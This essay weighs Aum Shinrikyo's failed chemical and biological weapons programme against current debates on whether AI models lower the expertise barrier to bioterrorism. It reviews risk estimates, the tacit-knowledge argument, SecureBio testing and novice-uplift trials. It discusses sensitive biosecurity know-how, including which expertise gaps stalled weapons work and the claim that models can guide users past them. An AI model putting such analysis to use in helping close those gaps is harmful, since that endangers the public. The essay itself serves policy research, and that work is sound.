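Bergen argues that officials in the Bush administration overestimated what terrorists could do after 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Bergen thinks knowing more about Aum would have made them more sceptical. The group had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its sarin killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway. He thinks such groups could build weapons of mass "disruption" but not of mass destruction.

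Danzig and his co-authors emphasise that Aum kept trying for five years and found a weapon that worked, and that the police closed in only after the cult had used it in two cities.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, but Bergen leaves out some that matter. He treats the subway toll as a measure of what a group with money and scientists could achieve, although it reflects a hurried attack with newly made sarin. He also omits the deaths in Matsumoto and the failure of Satyan 7, though the latter could have strengthened his case.

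They differ more on how well Aum represents other groups. Danzig and colleagues call it idiosyncratic, which leaves open whether a more sensible group could do better. Bergen offers a second case, the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but also produced only crude chemical weapons. That counts against the idea that Aum fell short merely because it was strange.

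However, Aum was unusually determined to get these weapons. Bergen points out that most terrorists prefer easy, reliable methods. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, more than twice as many as died in all of Aum's sarin attacks. Most groups therefore have little reason to try what Aum tried, and their lack of success with chemical and biological weapons is weak evidence of how a determined group would fare.

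The deepest disagreement is about how to weigh a disaster that is very unlikely but could kill enormous numbers of people. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of one such disaster, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. He put the present chance at 0.15 per cent a year, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year. He estimated that if AI greatly increased the number of people able to carry out such an attack, the chance would rise to about 1 per cent and the expected deaths to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates for the AI scenario were lower, at 0.6 per cent and 8,000 deaths.

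The historical record cannot settle the argument because the estimated risks are so small. If the risk of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one is 0.9985²⁵, or about 96 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, almost seven times as great, the chance is still about 78 per cent. Both a sceptic and a worried analyst should therefore expect 25 years without such an epidemic.

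Aum's case is weak evidence about this danger, because neither botulinum toxin nor anthrax spreads from person to person as an epidemic requires. Righetti treats anthrax as a separate problem that needs its own analysis.

Bergen believes that AI and new biological techniques will probably let terrorists make pathogens that earlier groups could not. He ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He finds Aum's case reassuring about the past but not about the future, and that difference depends on whether a lack of expertise was what held earlier groups back.

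### What state programmes add

Aum's history alone cannot show whether the biological work failed because of Endo or because of the task itself, but comparison with other programmes helps. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined the American and Soviet state programmes alongside the smaller efforts of South Africa and Aum. She found that gathering information and experts was not enough for success in any of them. Results also depended on how leaders organised the work, managed people and let them share what they knew, all of which secrecy made harder.

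The superpowers had far better biologists than Aum did. If their programmes ran into similar trouble, Endo's shortcomings cannot fully explain Aum's difficulties, and Danzig's general account becomes more plausible. Lack of skill may still have mattered as much as poor organisation in Aum's case, or more, since a group can have both problems.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expanded the argument into a book in 2014, based partly on interviews with former staff of the Soviet and American programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discussed it in a scholarly roundtable. In her introduction, Lynn Eden describes how central planning, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. Asahara's lieutenants had likewise exaggerated their progress to please him. Yet the Soviet Union still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, so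 bad organisation need not stop a programme with state funding and decades to work.

In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses a Soviet case to explain why written instructions may not be enough even for specialists. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new site in Kazakhstan, the staff there had extensive documents and samples but could not make the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original.

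She concludes from such cases that tacit knowledge is more than a scientist's feel for laboratory work. Some skills belong to one person, who may not be aware of them. Others develop as a team works together, so no single member has them all, and they tend to be lost when the team breaks up. This adds to Danzig's account, in which the main problem is a shortage of suitable individuals. On her view, even a better biologist than Endo would have struggled without an experienced team.

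The Soviet example may exaggerate the difficulty for terrorists, since an army wants large quantities of a dependable weapon and a terrorist group might settle for much less. Aum's biological programme failed even by that lower standard. Eden also asked whether the argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and the same question now arises about AI.

### Can advice replace experience?

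Early assessments of AI's biological risks were mostly reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. Concern had grown by January 2026, when several participants at an expert meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that general-purpose models could make biological knowledge usable by more people, including malicious ones. Others worried more about specialised design tools that could extend what skilled people can do.

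In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey made the most direct attack on the idea that tacit knowledge offers protection. They wrote in the first version, a June 2025 preprint, that existing safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that making biological weapons requires such knowledge. RAND, an American research organisation, published the final version that December.

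They start by defining tacit knowledge as whatever people cannot easily put into words, so any part of it that someone manages to describe is no longer tacit. They propose breaking practical skill down into separate abilities and asking which of them an AI model could explain. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they conclude that tacit knowledge is not really a barrier, because each of these abilities can be explicit and AI models might be able to give guidance on it.

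Brent and McKelvey support their argument with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned largely from the internet, solving practical problems as he went. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than much of what biologists do with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding biological task. They concluded from this that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

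Breivik's case is weak evidence for a claim about biology because he was doing chemistry, which Danzig and colleagues had already judged easier to learn from written sources. The number of steps in a task is also a poor measure of how much of it someone can learn from text. Breivik is known because he succeeded, while people who tried the same thing and gave up are much harder to count.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a model's advice, however detailed, is still explicit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey could judge their models' answers because they knew what a good answer looked like, but a beginner may not notice when the advice is wrong. Even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions, and reading them does not give anyone the manual skill to carry them out.

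Her reply is less convincing for the part of expertise that involves diagnosing problems. Transformer reports that in 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, tested AI models on practical problems meant to require laboratory experience. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice. A model can hold them all, so some of what Danzig's team would have counted as tacit knowledge may be explicit knowledge that nobody had gathered in one place. This explanation applies less well to manual skill and a team's shared habits.

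### Trials with real people

Researchers can test part of this dispute by giving some beginners an AI model and comparing them with others who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) included 10 beginners without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. All the tasks were on a computer, so the study could measure knowledge and reasoning but not laboratory skill.

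Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked without human help, and the assessors did not know who was in which group. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the main sequence of work. The difference was far from statistically significant.

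The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling, but they make a much larger benefit unlikely for those models and users.

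These results count against Brent and McKelvey's strongest conclusion, since beginners given accurate guidance by a model did not reliably succeed at the work. But the models tested are now more than a year old and AI has improved greatly since, so the trial does not show the limit of what current systems could do. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had already modelled what would follow if future systems passed such a test.

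The participants also differed from Aum's scientists. Most were undergraduates working alone, whereas Endo was a trained virologist with money, staff and years to work with. The more relevant question for Aum is whether AI could help a trained scientist working outside his own field. According to Transformer, tests at Google and Anthropic generally found that models sped up experts' research but could confuse beginners. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about skilled people than about novices. If they are right, a null result among novices is only limited reassurance about someone like Endo.

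### Secrecy, rank and the police

Even an AI model that gave perfect scientific advice would not have solved several of Aum's problems. It could not have changed a hierarchy that put religious rank above competence. Leaders who ignored the signs that their botulinum product was harmless might also have ignored a negative assessment from the model.

Secrecy made it hard for Aum to get second opinions. An AI model could offer them without another person joining the conspiracy, but the company running the model might notice the questions. A secretive group would also still have trouble building the experienced team that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential.

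Police attention hindered Aum in another way, by interrupting the programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley names Aum, along with Iraq and the Soviet Union, as a case in which the threat of discovery alone could make a programme halt, move equipment or destroy material. She therefore favours inspections and export controls over rules aimed first at new technology. An essay in TIME warns that AI could also help people conceal their activities and evade such controls. If so, police would also lose some of their advantage.

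It is hard to tell how much these obstacles mattered compared with missing expertise. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever taken place, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. There is better evidence that terrorist groups will at least try AI tools. Bergen cites a July 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of that work involved weapons of mass destruction.

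Danzig's later work on AI has dealt largely with cybersecurity. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he listed "bio-attacks derived from knowledge in AI" among AI companies' worries. He complained that the companies gave national security too low a priority. It is unclear from the remark whether he thinks a model could have supplied what Endo lacked.

Other critics think the companies worry about too few kinds of attack. The TIME essay notes that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but do not say whether the models could assist a chemical attack. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who similarly argue that concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves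 threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Danzig's team described an organised group whose one effective weapon was chemical, and a test built around a lone attacker with a virus would miss most of that.
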